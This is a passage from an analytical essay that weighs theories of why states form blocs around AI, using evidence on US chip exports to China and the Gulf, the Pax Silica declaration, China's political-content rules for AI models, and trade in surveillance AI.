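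Commercial interests, however, favoured selling chips to China. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200. The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the United States en route to China (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals. By May 2026 the bureau had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though the records do not confirm any deliveries (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

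China then held back the trade. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but has since stopped shipping them without saying why. Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies need more computing power. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were needed (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)).

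The theory of rival goods predicts that states will compete for scarce chips whatever their cultures. China's import limits are consistent with this, but they show that relying on a rival's chips is risky, because the seller can cut off the supply. A government may prefer fewer chips now so that it can build its own chip industry.

### Chips for the Gulf

The UAE is the clearest case in which interests predict a different result from culture and regime type. In July 2026 the American government moved the UAE into the export category that includes many of America's closest allies. UAE government agencies and two Emirati AI companies can now buy advanced chips without licences.

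The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives military and commercial reasons for treating the UAE more favorably. The UAE had helped the United States in its war with Iran. It is also the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, has invested more than $1 trillion in the United States and has its own export controls. The rule does not mention democracy, human rights or shared values. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, likewise describes the rule as a boost to relations between allies and an opportunity for American technology companies.

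Military help seems to have mattered more than money in the last step, when the UAE gained freer access to chips. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since Biden's presidency. The two governments agreed on AI cooperation in May 2025, after the UAE promised to invest up to $1.4 trillion in the United States, but companies still needed licences. They gained freer access only after the UAE joined the fighting against Iran. The Chinese news site Guancha, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, describes dozens of Emirati air strikes on Iran and hundreds of intercepted missiles. A July 2026 headline in the Hindustan Times presents the chips as a reward for Emirati help in the war.

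This supports a loose version of the alliance account, though the UAE has no treaty like NATO's with the United States. Saudi Arabia's case is stronger evidence that money matters. In November 2025, before the war, the American government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company. That same week, Saudi Arabia promised to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States and the two governments signed a defence agreement, so even here money and security are hard to separate.

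Emirati companies without approval still need licences for advanced chips, which companies in most of the world do not. The two approved AI companies must become American by 6 April 2027 or apply again. These conditions could reflect regime type, with the United States trusting the UAE less than it trusts democracies, but concern about chips being diverted to China would produce the same conditions. When the United States extended its chip controls to dozens of countries in 2023, it included Mongolia and Moldova, which are democracies, as well as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

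A private interest may also have played a part. Guancha reports that a fund belonging to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls the Emirati AI company G42, invested $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company shortly before Trump's second inauguration. Democrats in Congress suspect an exchange of favours. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Kessler said the discussions did not involve the Trump family. All four accounts assume that a government acts for the state as a whole, so none would cover this case if the Democrats were right.

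### An American supply-chain group

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips and other materials for AI. In November 2026 ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration against unauthorized transfer and misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE.

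If civilization decided who joined, an unusually large share of the pairs in this group should come from the same civilization. Ten countries form 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). The United States, Australia, Britain and Israel make six Western pairs if Israel counts as Western, as it does in Gokmen's classification. South Korea and Singapore make one Sinic pair, and Qatar and the UAE one Islamic pair:

(6 + 1 + 1) ÷ 45 ≈ 18 percent

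In Gokmen's data, about 18 percent of all country pairs belong to the same civilization, so the group is about as mixed as ten countries picked at random.

Regime type explains the list of signatories better, since seven of the ten hold competitive elections that can change the government. But the other three are Singapore and two Gulf monarchies, which the United States wanted for their technology or money. Alliances explain why Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea signed, since all four have defence treaties with the United States. India has no such treaty, but its signature fits the interest account, which predicts that India will side with whoever offers technology.

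The Netherlands did not sign the declaration in San Francisco, which is a problem for the interest account. The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, so both sides would gain from Dutch membership. Still, the declaration required little of its signatories. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

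### The best case for blocs

China's rules on political content are the strongest evidence that regimes of different types want different things from AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine the state. A 2024 Chinese technical standard describes how to test for this. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them have to be acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those it is tested on.

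Taiwan shows why regime type explains these rules better than culture does. It shares much of China's language and tradition, but it is a democracy, and the AI law it passed in December 2025 has no such political test. The Communist Party is probably just protecting its own power, as an interest theorist could argue. This is consistent with the regime account, because a party that never faces a competitive election has more to fear from what a chatbot tells the public.

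American policy has moved a little in the same direction. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy language models only if they meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order restricts government purchases, not what citizens may read, so it is a much weaker measure than China's.

Exports of surveillance technology also partly support the bloc account. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import Chinese surveillance AI, particularly in years of unrest. They found no such pattern for AI from the United States or for other advanced technologies from China. Rulers who fear their own people therefore seem to have a particular demand for Chinese surveillance AI.

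Democracies also use AI surveillance. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found it in 51 percent of advanced democracies in 2019, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Wealth may explain the higher share among democracies, and the count does not cover how governments used the technology. When a democratic city buys a Chinese camera system, the purchase is better evidence of a good price than of a shared ideology.

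Democratic governments have also tried to organize a bloc of their own. Days before leaving office in January 2025, Biden's administration announced a plan to give 18 partners almost unlimited access to American AI chips and to cap sales to most other countries. All 18 were democracies, as a bloc theorist would expect. But the plan left out Poland, Portugal and Greece, which are democracies and NATO allies, and it capped sales to India and Israel. Trump's administration withdrew the plan in May, before it took effect.

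The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which Canada and France proposed, has lasted longer. Since 2020, its members have worked for AI that respects human rights and their "shared democratic values". Most members are democracies, and China and Russia do not belong. Brazil and Serbia are members, but both also helped found China's organization in Shanghai in July 2026.
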